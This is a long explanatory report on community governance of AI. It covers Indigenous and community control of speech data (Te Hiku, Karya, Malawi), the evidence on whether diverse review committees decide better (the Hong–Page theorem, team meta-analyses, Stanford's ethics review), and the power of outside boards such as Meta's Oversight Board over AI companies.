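- Authority to control: they should decide who uses the data and how.
- Responsibility: users should be able to show how their work supports the people concerned.
- Ethics: the people's rights and wellbeing should come first at every stage.

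CARE complements an earlier set of principles, FAIR, under which scientists should make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A CC0 release can satisfy FAIR completely while giving the community no authority over the data. Such a release is compatible with CARE if the community chose CC0 knowing the choice was permanent. CARE isn't a law, and it doesn't specify who may choose on the community's behalf.

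Te Hiku's model works well by the organisation's own measure. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model's word error rate fell from 27% to 10% as the training data grew from about 400 to 5,000 hours. ElevenLabs, which sells transcription, reports Māori error rates of 15.6% for its own product and 36.5% for a version of OpenAI's Whisper. These figures come from a different test, FLEURS, so they don't show that Te Hiku's model is better.

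Te Hiku has good reasons to reject FLEURS. In *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, Duncan, Leoni and colleagues found that its Māori section contains sentences translated from Wikipedia, many with beginners' mistakes. For example, the translation of "heavy traffic" uses a word that describes a heavy object or a heavy heart. Four people read the sentences, and two of them pronounce Māori poorly. Te Hiku's replacement test has 37 speakers, including four born before 1930. When the model improved on these older speakers, it got worse on FLEURS, so a company that optimised for FLEURS could make its product worse at the speech Te Hiku most wants to preserve. But Duncan and colleagues acknowledge that Te Hiku's test favours its own region's dialect.

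Control of the data also gave Te Hiku control over releases. One new version made fewer errors overall but began to misspell "wh" as "h", which is how northern speakers pronounce it. It turned *whakamua* ("forward") into *haka mua*, which is gibberish. The language specialists refused to approve the model until engineers corrected the fault, partly by adding about 90 hours of recordings with more regional variety. A company that watched only the overall error rate would probably have released the faulty version. Participation clearly changed the decision to release and then the system's behaviour, though the specialists were Te Hiku's own staff, not a panel of outsiders.

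A restrictive licence may also persuade other owners to share their data. In 2024 the public broadcaster RNZ gave Te Hiku access to Māori recordings on condition that nobody made money from the access or reused the material in ways the two organisations had not agreed (RNZ, *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools*, 2024).

### Paying people for their voices

Karya, an Indian non-profit that grew out of Microsoft Research, pays people on low incomes to record and label data on their phones. In 2023 a TIME reporter met Chandrika, a teacher who had earned 2,570 rupees ($31.30) for about six hours of reading aloud in Kannada, roughly what she kept from a month of teaching after bus fares. Karya's minimum was $5 an hour, almost 20 times India's minimum wage, and it now pays up to $25 for complex language work, according to NDTV.

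Karya pays a high hourly rate, but its workers' average total earnings are low. By July 2026 it had paid $4.42 million in wages and signed up more than 200,000 workers. That averages at most $22 per worker, or less than five hours' work at $5 an hour. Some of them may have done no tasks, so active workers probably earned more. One contributor to a large speech project had earned $2,762. Karya has always described the work as supplementary income, and in 2023 it capped each person's earnings at $1,500 so that others could have a turn.

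Karya also reports that workers' annual income rose by an average of 25.8%. The baseline is the income workers reported in surveys, and 72% had none, so a percentage increase can't describe their personal earnings. MIT Solve's *Karya* gives the same figure for household income, which makes more sense. The evidence is better that this kind of work reaches women who couldn't otherwise take a job. In a randomised trial with 1,670 households in West Bengal, three times as many women took jobs when the work was flexible and could be done at home.

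Unlike other data companies, Karya promises its workers royalties. It told TIME that when it resells a dataset, it will divide all the revenue among the workers who created it, in proportion to their hours. If a company paid $20,000 for a dataset that took 10,000 hours to create, someone who worked six of those hours would get $12. Karya still promises royalties, but its July 2026 figures don't include a total for them.

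Making data freely available can also rule out royalties. Project Vaani, a large effort to collect data on Indian dialects, ended in 2025 after nearly 48,000 people had contributed, as Karya's *End of The Year 2025* (2025) reports. The data are now free to download, so there is no resale income for contributors to share. They were paid wages and may benefit from better software in their dialect.

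Unlike Te Hiku, Karya often supplies data to large companies. It worked with Google on 16 less widely used languages, and Google Translate now includes Kokborok, which was absent from digital tools until recently. In Nandurbar district, more than 400 native speakers helped build language systems for Bhili, which has ten million speakers. Karya publishes no error rates comparing these systems with commercial ones. Kalika Bali, a Microsoft researcher, told TIME that under 1% of the data she received from Karya contained errors, but she was an unpaid member of Karya's oversight board.

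### Trusts, cooperatives and commons

Communities can also create an institution to hold their data. Suppose the invented city's claimants record their calls to the benefits helpline, and a company wants to train a chatbot on the recordings. In a data trust, trustees decide whether the company may use the recordings and must act in the claimants' interests. In a cooperative, the claimants are members, elect the board and can share any income. In a commons, the claimants together make the rules for a shared pool of recordings and enforce them for as long as the pool is in use.

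The idea of a data commons comes from the work of Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel Prize in economics for showing that communities can manage fisheries and forests without exhausting them. A company can copy a recording without leaving fewer for others, which isn't true of catching fish. The danger for a data commons is that outsiders take the profit and people then stop contributing.

| Arrangement | Who grants access | Who can withdraw the data | Who is paid |
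|---|---|---|---|
| Open release (Common Voice) | Nobody needs to ask | Nobody can recall released copies | Nobody |
| Research network (Masakhane) | Each team, through its licence | A team can stop sharing but can't recall copies | Some annotators, from grants |
| Community licence (Te Hiku) | Te Hiku, for five tribes | Te Hiku, which holds the recordings | No individual; the benefit is collective |
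| Platform (Mozilla Data Collective) | The uploader | The uploader can refuse new requests | The uploader, once payments start |
| Paid collection (Karya) | Karya | Nobody, once the data are public | Workers, in wages and promised royalties |
| Trust | Trustees | Trustees | Whoever the trust's rules name |
| Cooperative | Members or their board | Members or their board | Members |
| Commons | The community, under shared rules | The community | Usually no individual |

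Collective control matters because one person's consent can affect other people. A claimant who shares her calls also helps a company learn how her neighbours speak. *Reimagining Data Governance for AI* (Verhulst, Zable and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a "social license", in which a community sets conditions for how others reuse its data, in addition to any individual consent.

None of these institutions automatically covers its own costs. Common Voice depends on grants and donations from funders including the Gates Foundation and the chipmaker NVIDIA, according to *Emerging Funding and Business Models for Data Commons*. The Mozilla Foundation has committed up to $10 million to the Data Collective.

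### The pilots in Malawi and the Philippines

A team at New York University is testing whether a commons can work with much less money. In Malawi, where many rural people can't read or get online, it is developing a toll-free number for reporting floods or violence in Chichewa, Chitumbuka or Chiyao. Local servers scan calls for urgent words and alert responders, and a university supercomputer produces better transcripts later.

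The Portulans Institute's *Introducing the Malawi Voice Data Commons* (2026) describes how communities are supposed to stay in charge. Traditional authorities lead committees that include women's leaders, young people, clergy and teachers and meet monthly to review how the system is being used. Communities own the data and can have it deleted at any time. By 2027, Malawian universities are to own the equipment and the government is to pay the running costs, while communities keep control.

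Withdrawing a recording completely may be difficult because the team uses the recordings to adapt Whisper to Chichewa. Deleting a recording from the server doesn't remove its effect on a model already trained on it, so complete withdrawal would mean retraining the model without it.

Portulans also states that the system cuts emergency response times from 72 hours to 6. It doesn't report how many emergencies these figures cover or when the response times were measured, and one of the project's two developers is a Portulans fellow. When the project won $100,000 in September 2025, the pilot had not yet taken place, according to Open Data Policy Lab's *Building The Future Of Public Interest Ai* (2025). The six-hour figure is best treated as a target until the team publishes response records.

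The team is also working with Kalinga State University in the Philippines on a collection of Indigenous knowledge. Communities there are meant to control how others digitise and use their traditional knowledge. The OECD post on AI's entire lifecycle, by a member of the team, calls both projects early experiments and gives no results for the Philippines.

The post acknowledges that in Malawi, travel, translation and payments for people who attend governance meetings cost more than a typical AI development budget, though it gives no amounts. Because committees are too slow for emergencies, responders can see essential data without waiting for a meeting. Women, young people and ethnic minorities may have little say even in a body that represents the community, and putting traditional authorities in the lead could make this worse. The system could also collapse when a short-term grant runs out.

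### Is it better to share or to restrict?

People who favour open data argue that a language needs as many developers as possible. A student in Nairobi can download a CC0 dataset without paying or hiring a lawyer. Large companies may also ignore a small language if they have to negotiate to use its data, and its speakers would then have to use software in English. The Malawi project could adapt Whisper only because OpenAI had released the model for anyone to use.

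The opposing argument is that equal access favours those with the most computing power. A company with thousands of processors can turn free recordings into a product and sell it back to the people who made the recordings. Te Taka Keegan, a computer scientist at the University of Waikato, makes this complaint about chatbots that write fluent Māori. Companies did not ask before training the chatbots on text that Māori had produced, and Māori own no part of the result.

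Who controls the data and what a community gains depend largely on whether the community can build its own tools. *Teaching the machines to speak* (Harley, 2025) reports that Te Hiku had decades of recordings, an 11-person data science team and seven years of government funding for its language platform. Few language communities have similar resources, but some tools need less than developers once assumed. Keegan and a student built a convincing synthetic voice for one Māori dialect from under eight hours of recordings, and are discussing with three tribes how to place it under the tribes' guardianship. Google helped pay for the work without asking for a share of it.

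The Māori language ended up in commercial AI despite Te Hiku's restrictions, but only because companies found other Māori data on the web. If speakers of a language with almost nothing online withhold their recordings and can't afford to build a model, they may end up with no speech software at all. For them, a licence that allows free use in their own region and charges large foreign companies looks like a sensible compromise, provided those companies are willing to pay. The two Dholuo datasets are an early chance to see whether developers will accept such terms or use the free version instead.

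### Can a community enforce its terms?

No well-known court ruling has enforced a Kaitiakitanga licence or NOODL. US courts have enforced conditions in open software licences, so people who give something away can sometimes keep some rights over it. But those cases relied on copyright in software. Nobody holds copyright in a language, and the copyright in a recording may belong to a speaker or a broadcaster rather than a tribe. According to the OECD post, the legal status of community ownership of data is unclear in most countries.

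Contracts have a different weakness, because they bind only those who agree to them. Mozilla Data Collective's *Terms of Service* bind anyone who downloads a dataset, and Common Voice (2025) requires users of one CC0 dataset not to share it further. A company that gets a copy from someone else hasn't agreed to these terms, and Mozilla can't use copyright to protect the CC0 dataset because CC0 gives up copyright. A community also has to discover the breach, which is difficult when developers don't disclose their training data.

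OpenAI disclosed some details of Whisper's training data. It trained the 2022 version on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours of Māori, according to *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023). That was more than three times the amount Te Hiku had used for its first model. Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) objected in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*. In a passage quoted by Willison (2023), they asked who had given developers the right to build on Indigenous data and release the result. In *Māori language governance & removal*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, mmitchell proposed consulting Māori and retraining Whisper without their language. The reply pointed out that the request was on the page of an English-only version. OpenAI's next major version, released in November 2023, still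 transcribed Māori. Even if OpenAI had agreed to the request, people who had downloaded the old model could have kept using it.

Communities have therefore mostly lost control of the data companies have already scraped, whatever the courts decide about compensation. They can still control recordings they haven't published, such as Te Hiku's interviews with elders, and any they make in future. Keeping these recordings on their own servers and reviewing each request for access protects the recordings better than a licence on a public file, because a company can't train on recordings it has never received. Communities can also test companies' products on private recordings and publish the error rates, as NIST does for face recognition. This would give them some influence even over a company that took its training data without asking.

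## Do more diverse committees make better decisions?

When communities set up committees to guard their own recordings, or cities ask outsiders to review an algorithm, organisers often look for members from varied backgrounds, partly out of fairness and partly because they expect a diverse committee to make better decisions. Two mathematical results support that expectation, but only under conditions that real committees may not meet. Studies of working teams find a very small benefit on average, and there is hardly any direct evidence from AI projects.

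### When mistakes cancel out

Suppose three members of the invented city's committee each estimate how many of every 1,000 honest claims the fraud score will delay, and the true number is 50. If they guess 40, 50 and 66, their average is 52, which is 2 off. If they guess 58, 60 and 62, their average is 60, which is 10 off, even though their guesses are closer together.

This follows from an identity that holds for any set of estimates:

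(group average − truth)² = average of (estimate − truth)² − average of (estimate − group average)²

The group's squared error equals the members' average squared error minus the spread of their estimates. The table shows this calculation for the two committees and for two more in which a new member replaces the person who guessed 62.

| Estimates | Group average | Members' average squared error | Spread | Group's squared error |
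|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 50, 66 | 52 | 118.7 | 114.7 | 4 |
| 58, 60, 62 | 60 | 102.7 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 58, 60, 98 | 72 | 822.7 | 338.7 | 484 |
| 58, 60, 30 | 49.3 | 188.0 | 187.6 | 0.4 |

The people who guessed 58, 60 and 62 are slightly better estimators on average than those who guessed 40, 50 and 66, but they do worse as a group because they all guess too high. Replacing one of them with someone who guesses 98 greatly increases the spread and more than doubles the group's error. If the newcomer guesses 30 instead, she is also a worse estimator than the person she replaces, but she is wrong in the opposite direction, so the group ends up almost exactly right.

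Adding a member who widens the spread of estimates therefore doesn't guarantee a better answer, since that member can raise the average error by more than the spread. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, calls the roles of ability and diversity in the identity asymmetric. A group must be right if every member is exactly right, but it can still be badly wrong if its members' estimates are widely spread.

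The identity also measures diversity in members' estimates, not in their backgrounds. Three people of different ages and ethnicities may all guess about 60 if they have read the same vendor's brochure, while three claimants with similar backgrounds may give very different estimates if they live in districts where investigators behave differently. And most committees argue and vote instead of averaging numbers. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, a simulation study, notes that earlier research found diversity mattered more than individual ability in estimation, but less in hard technical or mathematical problems.

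### The Hong–Page theorem

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, claimed that a group of randomly chosen problem solvers can beat a group of the best individual ones. They tested this in a computer simulation where 2,000 points lie on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. A problem solver is a list of three step lengths between 1 and 12, such as 1, 4 and 11. The solver with that list checks the point one step ahead and moves there if its value is higher, then does the same with four steps and eleven, and repeats the list until no step leads to a higher value. In a group, each solver starts where the previous one stopped, and the search ends when none of them can find a higher value.

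Over 50 trials, groups of the ten best solvers reached an average value of 92.6, and groups of ten random solvers reached 94.5. The best solvers tended to use the same step lengths, so they got stuck in the same places. Choosing solvers at random also lowered the group's average ability only slightly, because the solvers were nearly equal. In one typical run, the best solver scored 87.3 alone and the worst scored 84.3.

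Hong and Page added a theorem to explain the result. It assumes that:

1. No solver ever makes an answer worse.
2. No solver finds the best answer from every starting point.
3. Whenever the current answer isn't the best one, somebody in the pool can improve it.
4. One solver is better on average than all the others.

Under these assumptions, for suitable group sizes, a group drawn at random will outperform an equally large group of top performers, with probability one.

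An example adapted from Romaniega shows why. The city has four versions of a letter to claimants, from A (the worst) to D (the best). Ana can turn A into B and C into D, while Ben can only turn B into C. Ana is the better editor on average, but if she starts with A, she gets stuck at B. A second person with the same skills would get stuck there too. If Ben joins her, he can turn B into C, and she can then turn C into D.

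### Thompson's criticism and the replies

The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, showed that the theorem was false as published. The third assumption doesn't ensure progress, because solvers can switch between two equally good answers without getting any closer to the best one. Ruling out ties repairs the theorem. Thompson's larger objection is that the repaired version is trivial, because the assumptions already ensure that everyone together finds the best answer and that the top performer alone sometimes doesn't.

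The theorem also relies on having many copies of each solver. Thompson illustrates this with six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws have about a 99.9% chance of including all six. Ten thousand throws will produce more than fifty copies of the best solver, so the "fifty best" are one solver repeated fifty times. The theorem assumes that fifty copies achieve no more than one. An employer choosing among real applicants can't hire the same person fifty times, and fifty similar people would probably divide up the work. Romaniega adds that a large enough random group will almost surely include the best solver and always reach the right answer unanimously, unlike most committees.

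Thompson also reran the simulation and found that groups chosen to be as diverse as possible, by Hong and Page's measure, did worse than the median random group. She concluded that randomness, not diversity, explained Hong and Page's result.

Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, disagree with her on this last point. Hong and Page's measure counts the lists 5, 6, 9 and 9, 5, 6 as completely different, although they contain the same step lengths. When Grim and colleagues instead built groups to cover as many different step lengths as possible, those groups did beat random ones. They repeated the original comparison 1,000 times with groups of nine, and the random group won 97.6% of the time. They also report two earlier replies to Thompson. Page showed that the error about ties is easy to fix, and Kuehn argued that her other points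 do little to undermine the way political theorists use the result.

But Grim and colleagues don't think the simulation shows that diverse groups beat experts. Experts should do well on new problems of the same kind, but because the values are random, a solver that does well on one circle does no better than others on the next, so the "best" solvers are just lucky. The researchers therefore made neighbouring points more alike, so that skill on one circle carried over to another. When the values were smooth enough, groups of the best solvers beat random groups, though only narrowly (0.760 against 0.756 in one setting). Random groups did better again when solvers could choose from a wider range of step lengths. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, another replication, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models can't reliably show when.

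The assumption that everyone agrees on what counts as a better answer is especially doubtful in politics. Landemore, who proposed the global assembly on AI, has used the theorem to argue that democracies can make better decisions than experts. But in the case of the fraud score, claimants may want fewer delayed payments while the finance department wants to recover more money. A change that one side considers an improvement may be a loss to the other, and problem-solving skill won't settle that disagreement.

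Hong and Page distinguish functional diversity, meaning differences in how people approach problems, from identity diversity, such as differences in ethnicity or age. Their theorem covers only functional diversity. They warn that groups with diverse identities often have more conflict and less trust, which their model leaves out.

### What happens in real teams

The largest review of the evidence is Wallrich, Opara and colleagues' *The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (2024), which combined 2,638 results from 615 reports after a search in 13 languages. It separates demographic diversity (such as age or nationality) from job-related diversity (such as role or length of service) and cognitive diversity (such as personality or education). All three were associated with slightly better performance, but each correlation was below 0.1. Even at 0.1, if diversity and performance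 both follow a bell curve, a team that is more diverse than average has only about a 53% chance of performing better than average.

The link was stronger for complex or creative tasks, which is mildly encouraging for committees that have to imagine how a new system could go wrong. It was also stronger in cultures that put less weight on hierarchy and group loyalty, perhaps because junior members there find it easier to disagree.

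Earlier meta-analyses had found a small advantage only for job-related diversity. Van Dijk and colleagues (2012), as summarised by Wallrich and colleagues, found a correlation with performance of 0.05 for job-related diversity and −0.02 for demographic diversity, the latter indistinguishable from zero. Demographic diversity correlated negatively and significantly with performance (−0.05) when people rated the team, but not when researchers used objective measures. Raters may have marked diverse teams down unfairly, but there were also fewer objective results, which would have made a real link harder to detect.

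Averages this close to zero could hide benefits and costs that offset each other. *It's about the process, not the product*, a meta-analysis covering 38,304 teams, found that members of demographically diverse teams were more likely to divide one another into "us" and "them". If that makes people withhold what they know, a committee can recruit diverse members and still not hear their views. Most of this research is also correlational, so a link between diversity and performance may arise because successful firms find it easier to recruit diverse staff.

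### Juries and research ethics committees

In experiments, researchers can avoid that problem by deciding who works with whom. In 2006 the psychologist Samuel Sommers published a study of about 30 mock juries that considered the case of a Black man accused of sexual assault. Some had six white members and others had four white and two Black members. The mixed juries talked for about 50 minutes on average, compared with 38 for the all-white ones. They discussed more facts of the case (about 30 against 26) and made fewer factual mistakes (about four against seven). The extra time could explain the extra facts, but a longer discussion would normally leave room for more mistakes.

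White jurors accounted for part of the improvement, since they cited more facts and made fewer mistakes when they sat with Black jurors. About a third of white jurors in the mixed juries thought the defendant guilty before anyone had spoken, compared with half in the all-white juries. Expecting to discuss the case in a mixed group seems to have made them more careful, an effect that Hong and Page's models don't include. The experiment doesn't show that mixed juries reach more correct verdicts, because nobody knew the right verdict. Race was also relevant to this case, so the effect may be smaller when a committee discusses something unrelated to race, such as a chatbot's spelling.

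Research ethics committees are closer to the bodies that review AI. In the United States, federal rules require at least five members, including one non-scientist and one person from outside the institution. One person can fill both roles, so a committee needs only one lay member. Lidz and colleagues (2012) studied meetings at leading American medical centres and found that community members tended to play a smaller part in reviewing proposals than their colleagues, although they paid more attention to confidentiality. In interviews by Sengupta and Lo (2003), lay and outside members mostly valued the work, but many had felt that scientists on the committee didn't respect them.

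Neither study compared decisions made with and without lay members. The studies suggest that lay members notice somewhat different problems, which is an argument for including them, but they don't suggest that including them makes research safer.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

These committees rarely deal with the social effects of AI, because under the same federal rules they should not consider the long-range effects of applying research. In 2020 Stanford University set up a separate panel, the Ethics and Society Review, to consider such effects. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), who helped to create the panel, describe its first year in *ESR*.

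Researchers who apply for money from Stanford's AI institute must submit a statement of their project's risks to society and what they will do about them. Two members of a review panel read each proposal the institute wants to fund, one from a relevant field and one with a complementary view, and they may ask for changes. The panel is advisory because the institute makes the final decision, but researchers can't ignore it because the institute releases no money until the review is complete.

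The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked all six large projects and ten of the small ones to respond to its concerns, and eventually supported every project. The panel asked one team building AI tutors whether schools might use them to replace teachers, and whether software that tried to keep students enrolled would neglect those most likely to drop out. The team promised to design for classrooms with a teacher present and to test the system with diverse groups of students.

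Panel members raised risks that the researchers hadn't mentioned for 26 of the 35 small projects, so outside readers do seem to notice things that applicants miss or leave out. It is less clear how many projects changed. In a survey answered by researchers from 23 of the 35, 58% of respondents said the review had influenced their design. Bernstein and colleagues then interviewed 16 researchers:

- Four named a concrete change. One was rethinking the project's main research question to put privacy first.
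- Six expected the review to influence later decisions, but were at too early a stage to name any.
- Five reported no change.
- One said the review might have changed the project if the data collection had not already finished.

All of these figures come from the researchers themselves. The interviewers came from outside the panel and the funding programme, which reduced the pressure to be polite, but some applicants had chosen this grant because of the ethics review. Bernstein and colleagues had no record of what participants thought beforehand and no comparison group, so they can't say how many would have made the same changes without the review.

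The evaluation provides even less evidence about diversity. The panel's members came from nine departments, including anthropology, computer science and medicine, but all were Stanford faculty. Bernstein and colleagues call the absence of community members an obvious limitation. Stanford's AI institute reports that by November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals for over $67 million of research (Stanford HAI, 2024). Panelists had warned that 26% of projects excluded affected communities from the design, development or use of the AI. In its 2024 account, the institute still describes the panel as experts from various disciplines and does not report how many projects changed.

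Stanford could test fairly cheaply how the choice of reviewers affects its reviews. It could randomly assign each proposal to one of three kinds of pair: two computer scientists, a computer scientist and a sociologist, or a computer scientist and somebody from the affected community. Outside assessors who didn't know which pair had read a proposal could then count the serious risks each pair found and, a year later, check what the researchers had done about them.

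### When one reviewer raises an ethical problem

*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens after reviewers raise ethical concerns at ICLR, a leading AI conference that publishes its reviews. It follows 446 papers that a reviewer had flagged for ethical reasons and that were rejected or withdrawn, then later appeared elsewhere. Between the two versions, nothing relevant had changed in 217 papers, and in 153 the researchers had mainly changed how they described the problem. Only 76 papers (17%) had changed the methods or procedures at issue, for example by removing details that identified people.

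The 17% isn't directly comparable with Stanford's 58%, because Nishi and colleagues inspected the papers while Stanford asked the researchers. They also didn't compare flagged papers with similar unflagged ones, so some of the 76 might have changed anyway, and they would have missed projects that researchers abandoned because of a warning. Stanford's panel has more leverage because it acts before researchers receive funding, whereas conference reviewers see a nearly finished project and lose their influence once they reject it. In the 25 cases that Nishi and colleagues read closely, researchers often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left them out of the next version.

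In most of those 25 cases, only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern. On a committee with one claimant, the claimant could easily be the only member to raise such a concern.

### Choosing members and making sure they count

The evidence supports choosing people for what they would notice, not just for the categories they fill. The city could list the ways its fraud score might fail and ask who would likely spot each one. Somebody who has lived in temporary housing knows why honest people change address, a former investigator knows which districts got the most visits, and a statistician can check the error rates. If the score might treat ethnic groups differently, experience of that treatment is relevant too. Publishing the list would also help the city defend its choice of members, since disputes over membership can end a committee, as they did Google's AI council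 in 2019.

How members work together matters as much as who they are. In the earlier example, three people guessed 40, 50 and 66. If the one who guessed 66 were a confident engineer who spoke first, the other two might move halfway towards him, to 53 and 58. The individual guesses would then be slightly better on average, but the group's average would rise from 52 to 59, and its error from 2 to 9. Members should therefore write down their views before discussing them, as Stanford's panel members do.

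The chair also has to decide which concerns deserve discussion. If four members rate their concern about a proposal at 1 out of 5 and the fifth, a blind claimant, rates hers at 5, the average is only 1.8. A rule that any single 5 puts the proposal on the agenda would protect her better than an average. Stanford's panel sends its first comments to researchers anonymously to avoid damaging relations between colleagues. A claimant who criticises the agency that pays her rent may need anonymity even more.

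The majority can still hear a lone claimant out and then outvote her. Two or three claimants can support one another and are harder to dismiss as a single unusual case, but they are still a minority. If the city wants their objections to affect the outcome, it can require a written answer to each one before release, or give the claimants a veto over a few specified matters, such as stopping a payment before anyone has checked the claim.

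## What can an outside board make an AI company do?

A company can ignore or abolish an outside committee unless it has given up that right. Most outside bodies can only advise, but a few have legal powers to overturn a company's decision, appoint its directors or halt a release. Outside members have changed some companies' products, but there is no well-documented case of their stopping the release of a large AI model, although the bodies best placed to do so work in private.

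### Five design questions

*How to design an AI ethics board*, by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, identifies five choices for a company: the board's responsibilities, legal structure, members and resources, and whether its decisions are binding.

Schuett and colleagues describe six possible responsibilities for an outside board. It could advise the company's directors, oversee releases and publications, help to assess risks, review how the company manages risk, interpret its ethical principles, or protect whistleblowers. These jobs need different kinds of board. A board that oversees releases needs technical knowledge and preferably the power to delay a release, while one that protects whistleblowers mainly needs to be independent of their managers. Schuett and colleagues also warn that a company's own teams may check a model less thoroughly if they rely on the board, which is dangerous if the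 board can only do a quick check.

Here is how six real bodies compare on the five questions.

| Body | Responsibility | Legal structure | Members | What binds the company | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's council (2019) | Advice on AI ethics | Panel that Google picked | Eight experts | Nothing | Four planned meetings |
| Axon's ethics board (2018–2022) | Advice on police technology | Panel that Axon picked | Experts, police and community advocates | Nothing | Staff at a New York University law centre |
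| Meta's Oversight Board (since 2020) | Rulings on posts, advice on policy | Separate company that a trust owns | About 20 experts | Rulings on whether a post stays up | Own staff, with money from Meta |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (since 2023) | Choosing directors | Trust | Up to five trustees, all experts | Its choice of four of the seven directors | Notice of some major company decisions |
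| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (since 2024) | Oversight of safety and releases | Committee of the non-profit that controls OpenAI | Directors, with a computer scientist as chair | Orders to change safety procedures or halt a release | Briefings from OpenAI's staff |
| OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI (since 2025) | Advice on mental health | Panel that OpenAI picked | Eight experts | Nothing | Regular meetings with OpenAI |

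Only Axon's board, which also included police chiefs, had members who represented an affected community. Facebook users can bring cases to Meta's Oversight Board but have no seats on it. The other four bodies consist of experts, so someone harmed by a chatbot has no formal way to bring a complaint to them.

The two panels at the top of the table no longer exist, and they failed for different reasons.

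### Google's council and Axon's drone

Google announced its council, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, in March 2019. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one of the eight members, Kay Coles James, because of her statements about transgender people. James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. One academic withdrew from the council, and Google shut it down nine days after the announcement, before it had met.

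The council ended quickly, before it had given any advice, so it provides little evidence of what advice can achieve. Google had picked all the members, so it could not point to an independent procedure when people asked why James was there. A company can reduce the risk of being unable to justify an appointment by publishing its selection criteria before choosing members, or by letting outside organisations nominate them.

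Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, kept its ethics board for much longer. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, partly because the technology was less accurate for women and people of colour. Axon agreed not to sell cameras with face recognition for the time being. This is one of the clearest cases of an outside body changing a planned AI product, and the board did it only by giving advice.

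In May 2022 most of the board advised against a small police trial of drones that carry Tasers. Later that month a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon then announced plans to put such drones in schools, and Schuett and colleagues note that it did so without consulting the board first. Nine of the eleven members resigned in June, and Axon paused the project.

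The resignations seem to have had more effect on the drone plan than the board's vote against it, though the plan also drew wide public criticism. But members can resign only once, and later that year Axon replaced the board with a council that comments on a limited number of products. In late 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition, which the old board had advised against. The technology had improved by then, so a new review might have approved the test, but the old board could no longer carry one out.

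### How Meta's Oversight Board decides cases

Meta set up its Oversight Board after scandals over the misuse of Facebook users' data and Facebook's role in violence against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar. The board reviews Meta's decisions to remove posts or leave them up, following the same steps in each case.

1. A user who has lost an appeal within Meta asks the Board for a review, or Meta refers a difficult case itself.
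2. A committee of Board members chooses cases that could affect many other users.
3. Five members, including at least one from the region concerned, compare Meta's decision with the company's own rules and with international human rights law.
4. A majority of the whole Board approves the ruling, which the Board publishes with its reasons.
5. Meta carries out the ruling within a week. It has 60 days to reply in public to any recommendations.

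On the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026), Kenji Yoshino, a constitutional lawyer and Board member, compares step 3 to a court's work. Meta's rules are like statutes, and human rights law is like a constitution that the statutes must satisfy. The Board can therefore find that Meta's moderators applied a rule correctly but that the rule is bad.

The Oversight Board's binding power covers only whether particular posts stay up. Meta has promised to obey these rulings, and Yoshino says it always has. In a 2023 case, the Board ordered Meta to remove a video it had left up, in which Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened to have his opponents beaten. Meta complied even though Hun Sen could have blocked Facebook throughout the country. The Board also recommended suspending his accounts for at least six months, but that recommendation wasn't binding and Meta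 rejected it.

The Board has issued more than 200 binding decisions, a tiny fraction of the appeals it receives. Kate Klonick, a law professor who studied the Board's creation, estimates in the podcast that it takes perhaps one case in 100,000, or fewer. She thinks critics exaggerate this problem, because many of the other cases are simple mistakes that Meta is willing to correct. But a user whose post Meta wrongly removed has almost no chance of a hearing by the Board. The Board helps that user mainly if its decisions in other cases lead Meta to change its rules or how it trains moderators.

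Yoshino agrees that the recommendations have mattered more. Before he joined the Board, he repeatedly asked whether its decisions were binding, because he didn't want to be a "heat shield" for Meta. He now thinks many of the binding rulings correct errors that any careful reviewer would have caught. In one case, moderators had missed a post that used a joke about curtains to encourage transgender people to kill themselves. One order was enough to remove the post, but the Board also asked whether Meta trained its moderators to recognise such coded abuse.

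### Who counts the recommendations?

Meta had responded to 326 of the Oversight Board's recommendations by the end of 2025, according to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), though a response can be a refusal. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) reports that Meta has adopted about 75% of the Board's recommendations "either whole or in part".

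That figure is the Board's own count. A committee of Board members tracks what Meta does and publishes its assessment, which is better than letting Meta assess itself. But the Board has an interest in a high figure, which helps justify its funding, and its members depend on Meta for much of the evidence. The Board's tracker has a separate category for changes that Meta reports without publishing proof.

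Combining full and partial adoption also hides how many recommendations Meta adopted in full. The rate would be 75% if Meta fully adopted 75 of 100 recommendations, or if it fully adopted 15 and carried out a small part of another 60. And the rate depends on how much the Board asks for. Members who want Meta to agree can recommend modest changes, and a board that asked for more might achieve more with a lower rate.

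A better measure would weight each recommendation by the number of users it affects and account for whether Meta had already planned the change. Labels on manipulated media are a fairly strong example of the Board's influence. Yoshino says Meta didn't routinely label such material until the Board raised the problem in a case about an altered video of President Biden. When Meta announced wider labelling in 2024, it credited the Board. Other companies were also starting to label AI-generated images then, so Meta might have done something similar without the Board, perhaps later.

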